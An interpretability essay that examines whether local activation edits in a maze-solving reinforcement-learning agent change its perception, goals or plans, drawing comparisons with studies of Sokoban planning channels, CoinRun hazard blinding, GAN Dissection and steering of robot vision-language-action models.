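In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, the average score over all open squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. On a 10-step path, these scores mean that the mouse walks straight to the target 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, so it does this about twice as often when all eleven channels are edited. The mouse may reach the target more often than this, because every pause or detour counts as a failure.

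The score can also be high when the edit fails at a fork. Suppose a 10-step path has nine corridor steps that the mouse takes correctly 99% of the time, and one fork where it turns towards the target only 5% of the time. The score is 0.73, above both averages, although the edit has failed at the only point where the mouse had a real choice. A comparison with the unedited mouse on the same paths, or the probabilities at the forks alone, is therefore better evidence about the edit than the average scores.

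The researchers also put real cheese on each square in turn, without editing the network. This steered the mouse better than either edit. They concluded that the network must also track the cheese in ways that don't involve the eleven channels.

### Does the edit work equally well everywhere?

The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and without cheese it tends to head for the top right. The researchers found that the further a target was from the path between these two corners, the less likely they were to steer the mouse to it. When they applied the same edits to channel 55 in other mazes, the mouse's most likely route sometimes didn't change. Resampling showed the same pattern. When they copied activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead.

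The unedited mouse was also less likely to go to squares far from the path, which weakens this apparent evidence against an additive pull. Mini and colleagues divided the score with the edit by the score without it and found a ratio above 1 at every distance, so the edit helped even far from the path.

An edit with the same strength everywhere could produce this pattern. If it adds 1.5 to the log-odds of turning towards the target, a 50% chance becomes 82%, as in the toy model. But at a fork where the unedited mouse turns that way only 5% of the time, because it is heading for the corner, the same edit raises the chance to just 19%, so the mouse still usually ignores the second target. The edit multiplies the probability by 1.6 in the first case and 3.8 in the second, so a constant ratio wouldn't be the right sign of a constant pull. The right measure would be the change in log-odds at a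 fork, which the crossed design uses.

There is separate evidence for the existing pull towards the corner. Trim and Grayston removed the cheese from a maze and found that the mouse went up with more than 80% probability. To check whether it just preferred going up, they built a maze in which going left brought it closer to its goal, and it went left 96% of the time. Each test used a single maze, but the results agree with those from the other mazes.

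If the edit changes the mouse's beliefs, it should also work better in some locations than in others. The unedited mouse is less likely to go for real cheese when the cheese is far from the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese, and the distance from the cheese to that corner mattered most. Leaving it out lowered their accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. If the edit makes the mouse believe that there is cheese in the bottom right, the mouse should ignore the imagined cheese about as often as it ignores real cheese there.

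These explanations make different predictions for individual squares. If the edit creates a false belief, its effect should be weak on the same squares where real cheese has a weak effect, even after accounting for where the mouse was already going. If the edit adds a pull, it should change the log-odds by the same amount at every fork. The researchers mapped the effects of both the edits and real cheese square by square, so they have much of the data needed for this comparison.

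The corner's existing pull is unlikely to explain all of the unevenness, because different channels work in different places. Editing channel 88 has about the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 seems to steer the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top right. If the corner's pull were the only obstacle, a strong enough edit to any of these channels should work in the same places. The researchers also found that the rest of the network uses channels 42 and 55 differently. For channel 42, at least, some of the unevenness probably comes from how later layers process the channel, which can depend on position because of padding and the flattened layer.

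Agents with a weaker preference for the corner would help to separate these causes. Langosco and colleagues already trained one with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 by 15 squares, though a researcher would first have to find its cheese-tracking channels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* offers finer control. One of its methods for generating mazes places the cheese at random with probability α and otherwise in the usual corner, which is the top left in its version. A researcher could train agents with different values of α and apply the same kind of edit to each. If the preference for the corner causes the unevenness, the edit should work more evenly as α rises.

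### What a value of +5.5 means

The edit sets one point of channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times the channel's usual value at the cheese. Mini and colleagues chose +5.5 by trying different values on a single maze, because higher values steered the mouse better than natural ones. Researchers who steer language models also have to decide how far beyond the natural range to go.

A value nine times too high is hard to interpret as a belief. In the toy model, the agent can't be more than certain that there is cheese at a location, so a belief edit can't attract it more than real cheese would. An additive pull has no such limit. A researcher could therefore raise the value in steps from 0.6 and measure the change in log-odds at a fork each time. If the effect levels off at the strength of real cheese, that favours interpreting the edit as a belief. If the effect keeps growing beyond that, the edit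 does more than plant a belief about cheese. The results so far don't settle this, because even at +5.5 the edit steered the mouse less well than real cheese did.

The edit may need such a high value to outweigh the other signals about the cheese. When the researchers raise channel 55 at an empty square, the ten other cheese-tracking channels, and any other circuits that track the cheese, keep the values they have when no cheese is there. Raising all eleven channels to +1.0 worked slightly better than raising channel 55 alone to +5.5. If the other channels' usual values are similar to channel 55's, an edit of less than twice the natural size is enough when all eleven are raised together. This makes it less likely that the steering is merely an effect of one extremely large value, though the researchers also chose +1.0 because it worked well.

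The network's later activations can also help show whether it processes an edit as it would a natural change. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines them in a different agent, which pushes boxes onto targets. The study trains probes, simple models that identify a concept from the agent's activations, such as the route by which it will push a box. It then adds the corresponding pattern to the activations to make the agent choose a longer route than necessary. The edit counts as successful only if the agent solves the level by that route. The study also uses the probes to compare the agent's plan after four steps with and without the edit.

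The same could work for the mouse. A researcher could train a probe, using only unedited mazes, to read the cheese's location from the layers after the edited one, and then apply the edit. If the probe places the cheese at the edited square, this is weak evidence for a false belief. It is weak because the cheese usually attracts the mouse in unedited mazes, so the probe might learn to find whatever attracts the mouse. Training the probe on mazes where the mouse ignores the cheese and heads for the corner would make this mistake less likely.

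## Whether a spatially local edit must be perceptual

Editing a cell of channel 55 draws the mouse to a place that depends on which cell is edited. One could argue from this that such edits work on perception. An agent sees things at particular locations, so an edit that acts at one place in the picture looks like a change in what the agent sees there. A goal isn't tied to a location in this way, so a mouse that stopped wanting cheese should lose interest in it everywhere in the maze.

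The toy model supports part of this argument. In it, the belief p, the gain g and the fixed pull a all depend on the location x, but the worth w of an object does not. Lowering the worth of cheese lowers the score of every square that has cheese, so an edit that affects cheese in only one place can't be just a change to w. But we can conclude that the edit must be perceptual only if we also assume that nothing else in the network depends on location.

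### The cheese vector

Some of the best evidence for the argument comes from an edit that the researchers did not aim at any particular place. Let A(m, c, s) be the 32,768 activations at the edited layer when the maze is m, the cheese is at c and the mouse is at s. Mini and colleagues put the mouse on its starting square s₀, ran the network with and without the cheese, and took the difference:

V = A(m, c, s₀) − A(m, no cheese, s₀)

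This difference, V, is the cheese vector. They then let the mouse walk and replaced the activations A with A + αV at every step, so α = −1 subtracts the vector and α = +1 adds it. In channel 55, for example, the value at the cheese is normally about 0.6, and about −0.2 without the cheese, so V is about 0.8 there. Subtracting V lowers the value to about −0.2, and adding V raises it to about 1.4.

The team first thought that V might control how strongly the mouse pursued cheese in general. In 100 mazes, they measured the probability of stepping towards the cheese at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Subtracting V cut the median probability from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse mostly turned towards the corner instead, and the probability of doing anything else hardly changed. But adding V had almost no effect, which is unexpected if V can strengthen the pursuit of cheese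 as well as weaken it.

A ceiling effect on the choice itself doesn't explain this well, because a probability of 0.81 leaves room for an increase. The drop from 0.81 to 0.03 is about 4.9 in log-odds. An equally large increase would have raised 0.81 to 0.998, which the researchers would have noticed.

Peli Grietzer suggested that V changes the mouse's ability to see cheese at one place. Subtracting V would then make that place look empty, while adding V would give the mouse no information beyond what it could already see. In the toy model, the belief that there is cheese at x can fall from 1 to 0 but can't rise above 1.

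If Grietzer is right, a vector from one maze should work in another as long as the cheese is in the same place. A vector that changed how much the agent values cheese would work wherever the cheese was. The researchers tested this on mazes identified by seed, the number used to generate each maze. The vector from seed 0 did nothing in seed 3, where the cheese was elsewhere, but it worked in seed 795, which has different walls and colours but has the cheese in the same place. Vectors often still worked when the cheese was up to two squares away in each direction. Two maze squares are about 1.3 cells at this layer, so the vector tolerates a shift of little more than one cell.

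A convolutional network would produce much the same result whatever the layer encoded, so this result does little to support the perceptual reading. The two pictures behind V differ only at the cheese, and a convolutional layer can pass that difference on only to cells whose receptive fields include the cheese. V is zero in all the other cells, which make up a large part of each channel. If the layer computed "this is a good place to go" instead of "there is cheese here", V would still centre on the cheese. Subtracting V in a maze whose cheese was far enough from that position would still leave the signal at the real cheese unchanged and lower the values at a place that was already empty.

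A better test for a general desire would use a vector that isn't tied to one location. A researcher could compute V for cheese in many places, average the results, and subtract the average in new mazes. If the mouse then ignored cheese wherever it was, the layer would contain something closer to a general desire for cheese.

### Comparing the edit with hiding the cheese

If subtracting V hides the cheese, the edited mouse should behave like an unedited mouse in the same maze without cheese. Mini and colleagues compared the two at every open square. The action probabilities were practically identical in seeds 0 and 12, but differed in seed 7 and a few other mazes. They concluded that hiding the cheese is a good approximation of the effect of subtracting V, but not a complete account.

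When the mouse is on the starting square, subtracting V from the activations A(m, c, s₀) gives exactly A(m, no cheese, s₀). Once the mouse has moved, an exact match is no longer guaranteed, because V still comes from the starting square. The edit can then hide the cheese only if the cheese contributes about the same amount to the activations wherever the mouse is.

The vector V often still works when the mouse is on a different square or in a different maze, so it probably removes neither the mouse's next move nor a route. If the layer already contained the next move, the cheese's contribution would change as the mouse walked, because reaching the same cheese may require a step left from one square and a step up from another. If the layer contained a route, V shouldn't work in a maze with different walls.

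A spatially local edit could still be changing a desire. If an edit restores the activations of a maze without cheese, the mouse will behave as it would in that maze, whichever layer is edited. This is true even of a layer that encodes only how much the mouse wants to reach the cheese's square. One reader of the team's online write-up suggested repeating the subtraction at other layers. Applying it to the input image would just erase the cheese. The reader expected the subtraction to keep working in later layers until the network began to plan its moves, so the layer where it failed would show where planning starts.

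Turner tried the subtraction on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It worked on every network whose mouse ever detoured to reach cheese, although the result for the 2 by 2 network was ambiguous. In one maze, the 14 by 14 network's mouse weakly avoided the cheese instead of ignoring it. A mouse that couldn't see the cheese would have no reason to avoid it. Turner suspected that the edit was too strong for this network. If so, subtracting the vector can do more than make a square look empty, and an unusually low signal may cause later layers to steer the mouse away.

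### Closeness on the screen

Mini and colleagues took the effect of straight-line distance as a sign that seeing the cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. This effect also seems to point to perception, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. In their mazes, the straight-line distance and the number of steps have a correlation of 0.886, which makes the variance of each estimated effect more than four times what it would be if the two distances were unrelated. They report that the sign of the straight-line effect stayed the same in 2,000 repeated regressions, but their tables give the coefficient as +0.523 in a regression with six distances and −0.516 in one with three. Either one of these values is a misprint, or the sign depends on which other distances the regression includes.

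Mini and colleagues also ran the three-distance regression on 13 networks, including the 5 by 5 one, with about 550 mazes each. More steps made the mouse less likely to reach the cheese in all 13. A greater straight-line distance did so in nine, had no effect in three, and had the opposite effect in one. They are more cautious about straight-line distance than about the number of steps.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show what an edit changes. Seeing the cheese nearby might trigger a goal the mouse already has, so both perception and a goal would be involved. The cheese's influence might also fade with distance because each convolutional layer spreads it by only a cell or so.

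### Blind to cheese or blind to a place

If Grietzer is right that subtracting the vector stops the mouse from seeing cheese at one place, then the edit is perceptual. But it does not change the salience of that place, because it affects only cheese. Researchers who blinded a CoinRun agent to hazards also removed one kind of object from its view, without making a whole region less noticeable.

In the toy model, hiding cheese at x sets p(cheese at x) to 0, while making x less salient might set the gain g(x) to 0. If x contains cheese, both edits lower its score from 2 to 0, so we can't tell them apart. If x contains a hazard, hiding cheese leaves the score at −2 and the agent still avoids the hazard, but setting the gain to 0 raises the score to 0 and the agent no longer avoids it.

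In seeds 0 and 12, the edited mouse acted like an unedited mouse in a maze without cheese, even on squares close to where the cheese was. This suggests that it still registered the walls there. But the mouse might process walls, which are obstacles, separately from things it wants or avoids. Calling the edit "perceptual" therefore leaves open whether it changed a belief about one object or the influence of everything at that place.

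### Plans that have locations

In agents that play Sokoban, a local edit can change something other than perception. In this puzzle game, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. The agents use a recurrent convolutional network, which carries activations over from one move to the next. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel has one cell per square of the board. The network updates the layers three times before each move.

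*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* tries to read the agent's plans from these cells. The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. A probe's score for answer k is the dot product of 32 weights w_k and the 32 activations g at the square. The correct answers depend on what the agent does in the rest of the game, so they aren't properties of the square as it looks now.

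Probes that used a square's activations did far better than probes that used the picture of the board. Adding the activations of the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped. The network therefore seems to store each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

The researchers then used the probes' weights to edit the plan, by adding w_k to the activations g at a square:

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers designed 200 levels with two routes for the agent and 200 with two routes for a box. In each level, one route was short, which the agent normally uses, and the other was longer. At every step, the researchers added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added the pattern for a direction at one square, to start the agent or the box on the longer route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they used patterns from untrained,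 random probes, scaled to about the same size. They averaged the results over five probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better than the random ones, but the random ones sometimes worked too. The random probes' success rates for the agent's route had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some random patterns must have worked quite often and others hardly at all.

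Perception could also explain part of this result. The agent never steps onto a wall, so the pattern for "never" may include whatever the network uses to represent walls. If the edit made the agent mistake the short route for a wall, the agent would take the longer one because its belief about the board had changed. This explanation doesn't work for the directions, because nothing about an empty floor square shows that the next push from it will go left.

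Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a test that relies less on "never". They edited one square at a time in difficult standard levels. To make a box go up, for example, they raised the probe's score for "up" to a chosen level and set the scores for all other answers, including "never", to zero. The box then moved in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. Similar edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7.1% of the time.

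Many of the box edits failed where the push would have left the box stuck against a wall. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the success rate rose to 82.5%. If they stopped editing partway through a bad plan, the agent usually made a better one and followed it. We would expect this if the edit had changed a step in the plan but not the goal of solving the level. The researchers also offer another explanation, that they edited only one square and the activations at other squares still contradicted the edit.

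Probes became unnecessary when Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that individual channels contain the plan. In what they call a path channel, a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in that channel's direction. They sorted the network's 96 channels by hand and counted 59 as path channels. Another eight mostly mark where the targets are, though some mark boxes or the agent.

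To check this, they erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, and the agent's success rate at solving levels dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5%. There are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the rate by 41.3%. They also edited channels at 10,000 moments in play to make the agent choose a different move. These edits worked 86.3% of the time with the channels for boxes and 53.2% with the channels for the agent, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

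In this network, one channel may mark a target at a square while another marks a planned push to the right from the same square. Edits to the two channels are equally local, but the first changes what the network represents as being there and the second changes what it plans to do there. We therefore can't tell from an edit's location which kind of change it makes.

Value may also have a location. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues compare the values in path channels to estimates of how good a move is from a given square. High values spread along possible paths from the targets, negative values spread back from obstacles, and the path with the strongest values is chosen. The comparison is imperfect, since the values don't fall as a path gets longer, even though each step reduces the agent's reward. The toy model has a similar quantity, U(x), which scores each location. Unlike the worth of cheese,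 this score belongs to a particular square, so an edit that raised it directly would be local without changing what the agent sees.

An edit that acts everywhere also doesn't have to change a goal. Four channels in the Sokoban network copy the same information about the agent's next move to every cell of the grid. Editing these channels changed the next move 99.7% of the time, but they concern only that single step.

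### How the meaning of a cell changes between layers

The mouse's network has no memory, so it can't develop a plan over several moves as the Sokoban agents do. But its later layers also contain cells whose activity is tied to a place without representing what is there. An example is channel 121 in the last convolutional layer, seven convolutional layers after the edit to channel 55.

The clearest evidence comes from pairs of mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the mouse has to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Including rotated copies, there were eight mazes. The values in channel 121, summed over the grid, were about 36 in the two mazes where the mouse had to go up and between 1 and 11 in the other six. If the channel only tracked the cheese's location, its values would barely change when one wall did. The high values also appear only around the mouse, wherever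 the cheese is.

In mazes like those used in training, where the cheese is in the top-right region, a total above 30 almost always means the way to the cheese is up. With cheese elsewhere, the mouse still goes up about 95% of the time when the total is that high, but this usually takes it away from the cheese. The channel therefore predicts the move much better than the way to the cheese. Channel 73 shows the same pattern for moves to the right. When its total was above 30 and the cheese was outside the trained region, the mouse went right 98% of the time, although the cheese was that way only 33% of the time.

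Setting channel 121 to zero confirms that the channel affects behaviour. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful, the edit raised the mouse's success rate at finding the cheese from 40% to 52%. In 15.7% of the mazes only the edited mouse found the cheese, and in 3.5% only the original did.

The edit just removed one influence that made the mouse go up. It would probably make the mouse worse at finding cheese at the top of a maze, although these totals alone could suggest that it made the mouse keener on cheese. The position of the activity also means different things in different channels. The active cell shows where the cheese is in channel 55, but in channel 121 it shows where the mouse is, and which channel is active indicates where to go. A researcher has to find out what position means at a given layer before drawing conclusions from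 a local edit.

### Attraction to an empty corner

The top-right vector attracts the mouse to a place that contains no object. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more drawn to the top right when the maze had an open path to the corner of the grid. Turner opened such a path in a maze and subtracted the original maze's activations from those of the altered one. In both mazes, the mouse was on its starting square and the cheese was in the same place.

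In seed 0, the unedited mouse stopped well short of the corner, but it went all the way when the vector was added. The same vector also worked in seed 2, while in seed 28 it made the mouse go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the corner's priority and that the vector raises it. On their account, the edit changes a goal, even though that goal concerns a place.

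One of Turner's examples fits a pull towards a fixed point on the screen better than it fits a goal of reaching the corner. The game surrounds small mazes with walls on all sides, so the top-right corner of a tiny maze is near the middle of the picture. When Turner took a vector from a maze three squares wide and added it in a larger maze, the mouse went to the middle of the larger maze. A vector that made the mouse want to reach the top-right corner should have sent it to the larger maze's corner. This is only one pair of mazes, but anyone could repeat the test with many sizes.

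The edit could also be perceptual, even though there is no object in the corner. The two mazes used to compute the vector differ in their walls, so adding the vector may make the mouse "see" an open path that isn't there. This would explain why subtracting it had no effect in mazes that had no such path to hide. Adding the cheese vector also had no effect in a maze where the cheese was already visible. Turner said that he didn't know why either vector worked in only one direction, but both results make sense if each vector represents the presence of something at a place, since adding it would then matter when the thing is absent and subtracting it when the thing is there.

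If this explanation is right, subtracting the top-right vector should make the mouse less likely to go to the corner in a maze that has an open path to it. Adding the cheese vector in a maze without cheese should also attract the mouse to the empty square where the cheese used to be. If the vectors instead controlled general priorities, whether the maze has an open path or cheese should matter much less.

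It would also explain why the two vectors combine so well. When the researchers added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They were surprised that the edits didn't interfere with each other. If the cheese is far from the corner, though, little interference would be expected, because the vectors mostly change different cells.

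### Finding out what a local edit acts on

A local effect is evidence against a change in how much the agent values cheese in general. It could still come from a false belief, a change in gain, a fixed pull, a goal of reaching a place, or a change to one step of a plan. A researcher can narrow this down by moving the cheese, a wall and the mouse separately and checking which move alters the activations being edited.

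| What the activations represent | Cheese moves | A wall moves | Mouse moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the cheese is | Change | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| How attractive the cheese's square is | Change | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| The best direction from every square | Change | Change | Stay the same |
| The mouse's next move | Can change | Can change | Can change |

These patterns are idealised, and a real channel may mix several. The cheese vector mostly matches the top two rows, since it works in mazes with different walls and as the mouse moves, but it fails when the cheese is far from its original place. Channel 121 matches the bottom row.

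Moving things around can't distinguish the top two rows while cheese is the only thing the mouse seeks, because the place where it sees cheese is also the place that attracts it. A researcher has to put something else at the edited location to tell them apart.

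## Tests that change the object at the edited location

To separate the effect of a location from the effect of the object in it, a researcher can keep the edit the same and change the object. The researcher applies the edit to an empty square, then to the same square with cheese, with a distractor object that the agent was not trained to seek, and finally with a hazard. The hazard test best distinguishes the two salience edits, because an additive pull attracts the agent to the hazard, while a higher gain makes the agent avoid it more strongly.

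Mini and colleagues mapped the edit's effect only on empty squares. In other experiments they left the cheese in the maze and raised channel 55 at a different, empty square, and the mouse sometimes walked past the real cheese to get there. Nobody seems to have published a test of this agent with an object on the edited square.

To run this test, a researcher would have to draw a new object into the mouse's mazes, which contain only walls, corridors and cheese. To make the object a hazard, they would have to train the agent further, which might change channel 55 itself. The edit also replaces the cell's value, so it erases whatever channel 55 contained about the new object. The object could still affect the mouse through the other 127 channels. Adding 5.5 to the cell's value instead of setting it to 5.5 would preserve more of the object's signal.

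### Measuring the unedited agent first

An object that seems neutral to a researcher may not be neutral to the agent. When Langosco and colleagues separated a trained target's colour from its shape, the agent mostly followed the colour. In the version described in their first write-up, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. Cheese is also yellow, so a yellow key might attract the mouse without any edit. A researcher who edited the key's square would then attribute the key's effect to the edit.

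Keys can also become attractive through training. In Keys and Chests, another game in the same study, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent took detours to collect keys it didn't need. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its keys, which the game displays in the corner of the screen.

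An agent may place little value on the object it was trained to reach, so researchers need to check this before using that object in a test. In the platform game CoinRun, the only reward came from a coin at the far right of each level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. If a researcher used the coin as the valuable object in a test of gain, the edit might seem to do nothing, because multiplying a value near 0 has almost no effect.

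A researcher should place each object in the maze without making an edit, and record how often the mouse goes to it and whether the cheese-tracking channels respond to it.

### An agent with four targets

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, the follow-up study of an agent with several targets, comes closest to the full test. It uses Heist, a game from the same collection as the maze. The agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order to open locks, then reaches a gem.

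The researchers first swapped objects without editing anything. They recorded the network during a single walk through a T-shaped maze, with each of the four objects in turn at the end. The same channels were active each time, but at different levels. In two later layers, the channels' average activity over the walk correlated at 0.96 and 0.93 between objects. The mouse has channels that follow the cheese, but this agent seems to use the same channels for every target.

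The researchers next put one object in each arm of a cross-shaped maze without locks. The unedited agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. They then added the same number to every cell of every channel in a layer. Adding 4.8 at a late layer made the agent take the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. Steering towards or away from one object, the way the cheese vector does, worked much less well.

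The objects' positions varied between trials, so the uniform edit redirected the agent to a kind of object, as a goal edit would. But the researchers' explanation is closer to a belief edit. They found that activations are strongly negative in regions the agent still has to visit, and rise towards zero as it collects the objects there. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game. Adding a positive number therefore makes the network's activity resemble its activity later in the game, when the blue key is gone. On this account, the agent acts as if it already had the blue key, rather than having come to prefer green ones. The researchers are unsure why subtracting favours the red key, and at an earlier layer, adding a small positive number (0.30) favoured it.

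Another edit did act on chosen places. The researchers set activations to zero in some arms of the maze, and the agent always went to an unedited arm. When they moved the objects between arms, the agent still avoided the edited arms, whichever object was there. Editing just 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to cause this.

This test swaps the object at an edited location, and the result is evidence against the edit cancelling the agent's interest in only one kind of object. It fits a negative additive pull, which repels the agent whatever is there. But all the objects in Heist are worth collecting, so a gain of zero, or a belief that nothing in the arm is left to collect, would also make the agent ignore each of them. Putting a hazard in the edited arm would help separate a negative pull from a gain of zero, because the pull should make the agent avoid the hazard more, while a gain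 of zero should make it stop avoiding the hazard.

The researchers also changed one channel at a time at a single location, in a maze with all four objects. The same channel could send the agent to different objects, depending on the value they chose. This suggests that the effect depends on the object, which wouldn't happen if the channel exerted a fixed pull, but the objects' different positions might also explain the result. Most of the values that worked were above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so the researchers put more trust in edits that set activations to zero, which is an ordinary value.

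To check whether the channels mixed separate signals for each object, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Single features still redirected the agent to several objects. The researchers concluded that the agent selects targets by marking regions of the maze in shared channels, though they studied only one game and mostly one saved version of the network.

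### Blinding a CoinRun agent to a hazard

CoinRun has buzzsaws and moving enemies, while the maze and Heist have no hazards. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found features in a CoinRun network that responded to particular hazards. They then changed the network's weights by hand to blind the agent to buzzsaws, or to enemies moving left. Unlike an activation edit, this change was permanent, but they measured its effect on each hazard separately. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed because of each hazard.

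| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The buzzsaw edit made failures from buzzsaws about 34 times as common and didn't increase any others. The edit for enemies moving left was less selective, since failures from enemies moving right rose eightfold. But enemies can turn round, so the agent may have overlooked some of these while they were moving left.

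An edit that made the agent process hazards less in general would have increased failures from enemies as well as from buzzsaws. The buzzsaw edit therefore acted on one kind of object, wherever it appeared. But the agent would crash whether it failed to see buzzsaws or saw them and no longer minded them. In the toy model, a hazard scores 0 if either the belief p or the worth w is set to 0.

Hilton and colleagues also ran the original agent with the buzzsaws made invisible, and it failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit therefore produced about 39% of the extra failures that complete blindness to buzzsaws would. This figure measures how strong the edit was, but not whether it changed perception or goals, because an agent that didn't mind buzzsaws might crash as often as one that couldn't see them. The best reason to call the edit perceptual is that it removed a feature that detects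 buzzsaws. The researchers couldn't raise the 39% much past 50% without damaging the agent's other abilities, which suggests that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

The cheese vector would work poorly here because it is tied to one position and would soon miss a buzzsaw, which moves across the picture as the agent runs. Turner first gave such vectors a 70% chance of working at least as well as the buzzsaw edit, but lowered it to 40% for this reason.

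### Doors that appear only on buildings

A local edit can also fail because later layers suppress it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic pictures from random numbers, in *GAN Dissection*. In a network that generates pictures of churches, they found 20 channels at one layer that cause doors to appear. They set these channels to a fixed high value at one point of the grid and looked at the resulting picture.

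The edit was the same every time, but its effect depended on what was at the edited location. On a building, it produced a door of fitting size, angle and style, and it worked especially well where there was already a window or bricks. If there was already a door, it grew larger. In the sky or on a tree, no door appeared. *On the Units of GANs*, a shorter 2019 version of the work, traces the edit's effect through the later layers and finds that it is larger on buildings than near trees and sky. How the network suppresses the door remained an open question.

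This network has no goals and makes no choices, so neither gain on value nor a preference can explain the pattern. The mouse's network might do something similar. Its training never included cheese and a hazard on the same square, and its later layers might discard a cheese signal at a hazard's location. A researcher would then find that the edit attracts the mouse to empty squares but not to hazards, and might wrongly rule out an additive pull.

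Measuring how strongly the mouse avoids the hazard can help here. Avoidance should stay the same if the later layers discard the signal, whereas a higher gain should increase it. The researcher can also follow the signal from layer to layer, as in the church network, to see whether it fades sooner when the square contains a hazard.

### Robot arms that reach for the old place

Robot experiments show how an object swap can mislead without a baseline. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on altered versions of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks on which such models often succeed more than 90% of the time.

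One task is to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they left the place empty, the arm went there and grasped at the air. The arm made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with "xxx".

Zhou and colleagues describe single examples of these errors. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted such errors in six models. In five tasks, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the models closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 trials, and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, closed it at the old position in 121 of 200 trials and on the requested object in 42.

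These unedited models behaved like an agent with a strong additive pull. The arm went to the same place whether that place held the right object, the wrong one or nothing. If a researcher edited such a model to reach for the salad dressing and the arm went to the usual place, the test would show nothing about the edit. The soup is also not a neutral object, because other LIBERO tasks train the arm to pick it up.

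The same error can also have different causes. Zhang and colleagues left the objects where they were and asked for a different one. Three of the models went to the place used in the scene's original task in 367 of 400 trials, as if the scene alone determined the destination. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) describes the same failure, in which a model told to pick up the butter still picked up the soup. Zhang and colleagues' other three models, including π0.5, went to where the newly requested object had been in training in 545 of 600 trials, which is closer to a false belief about where that object is.

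When the object moved, π0.5's attention from the object's name to the picture followed it, and was about 6.4 times as strong at its new location as on the average part of the picture. The arm still usually went to the old location. An object can therefore be prominent inside a network without determining what the agent does.

### Steering a robot towards a named object

In π0.5, the instruction can affect the arm by two routes. It can pass through the parts of the network that process the picture, which then pass on where the named object is, or it can go directly to the parts that produce the movement. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route while the network ran, without changing its weights. They counted only trials in which the object had not moved to another place familiar from training. Blocking the route through the picture cut the number of successful reaches from 29 of 200 to 0,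 while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the objects in their usual places, 199 of 200 reaches still succeeded when the direct route was blocked, so a test without the swap would have missed the effect of blocking it.

They used this difference to steer the arm. If v is the movement that the network predicts, v_p is the part of it that depends on the picture route and v_d is the part that depends on the direct route, the edited movement is

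v′ = v + 5 × v_p − v_d

On ten tasks with swapped objects, this raised the share of trials in which the gripper first closed on the named object from 22.0% to 52.6%. For the milk, the number rose from 0 to 46 of 50 trials. The network received no object locations, so the edit didn't work by adding a pull toward a place the researchers had chosen.

The edit resembles a gain on the named object's influence. Strengthening the picture route didn't help with barbecue sauce, where the network's attention hardly distinguished the named object from others. We would expect this if the edit can only multiply an existing signal. But gain in the toy model applies to a location, whereas this edit applies to whichever object is named. The edit could also count as correcting a false belief, because it reduces the influence of the remembered location.

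Amplifying the whole instruction was less reliable. With a method that does this, the robot reached for the alphabet soup in 5 of 50 trials, down from 21, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter, which was now in the soup's old place. From those trials alone, it might seem that the edit made the robot target the butter. Moving the butter would show whether the arm follows it or still goes to the soup's old place.

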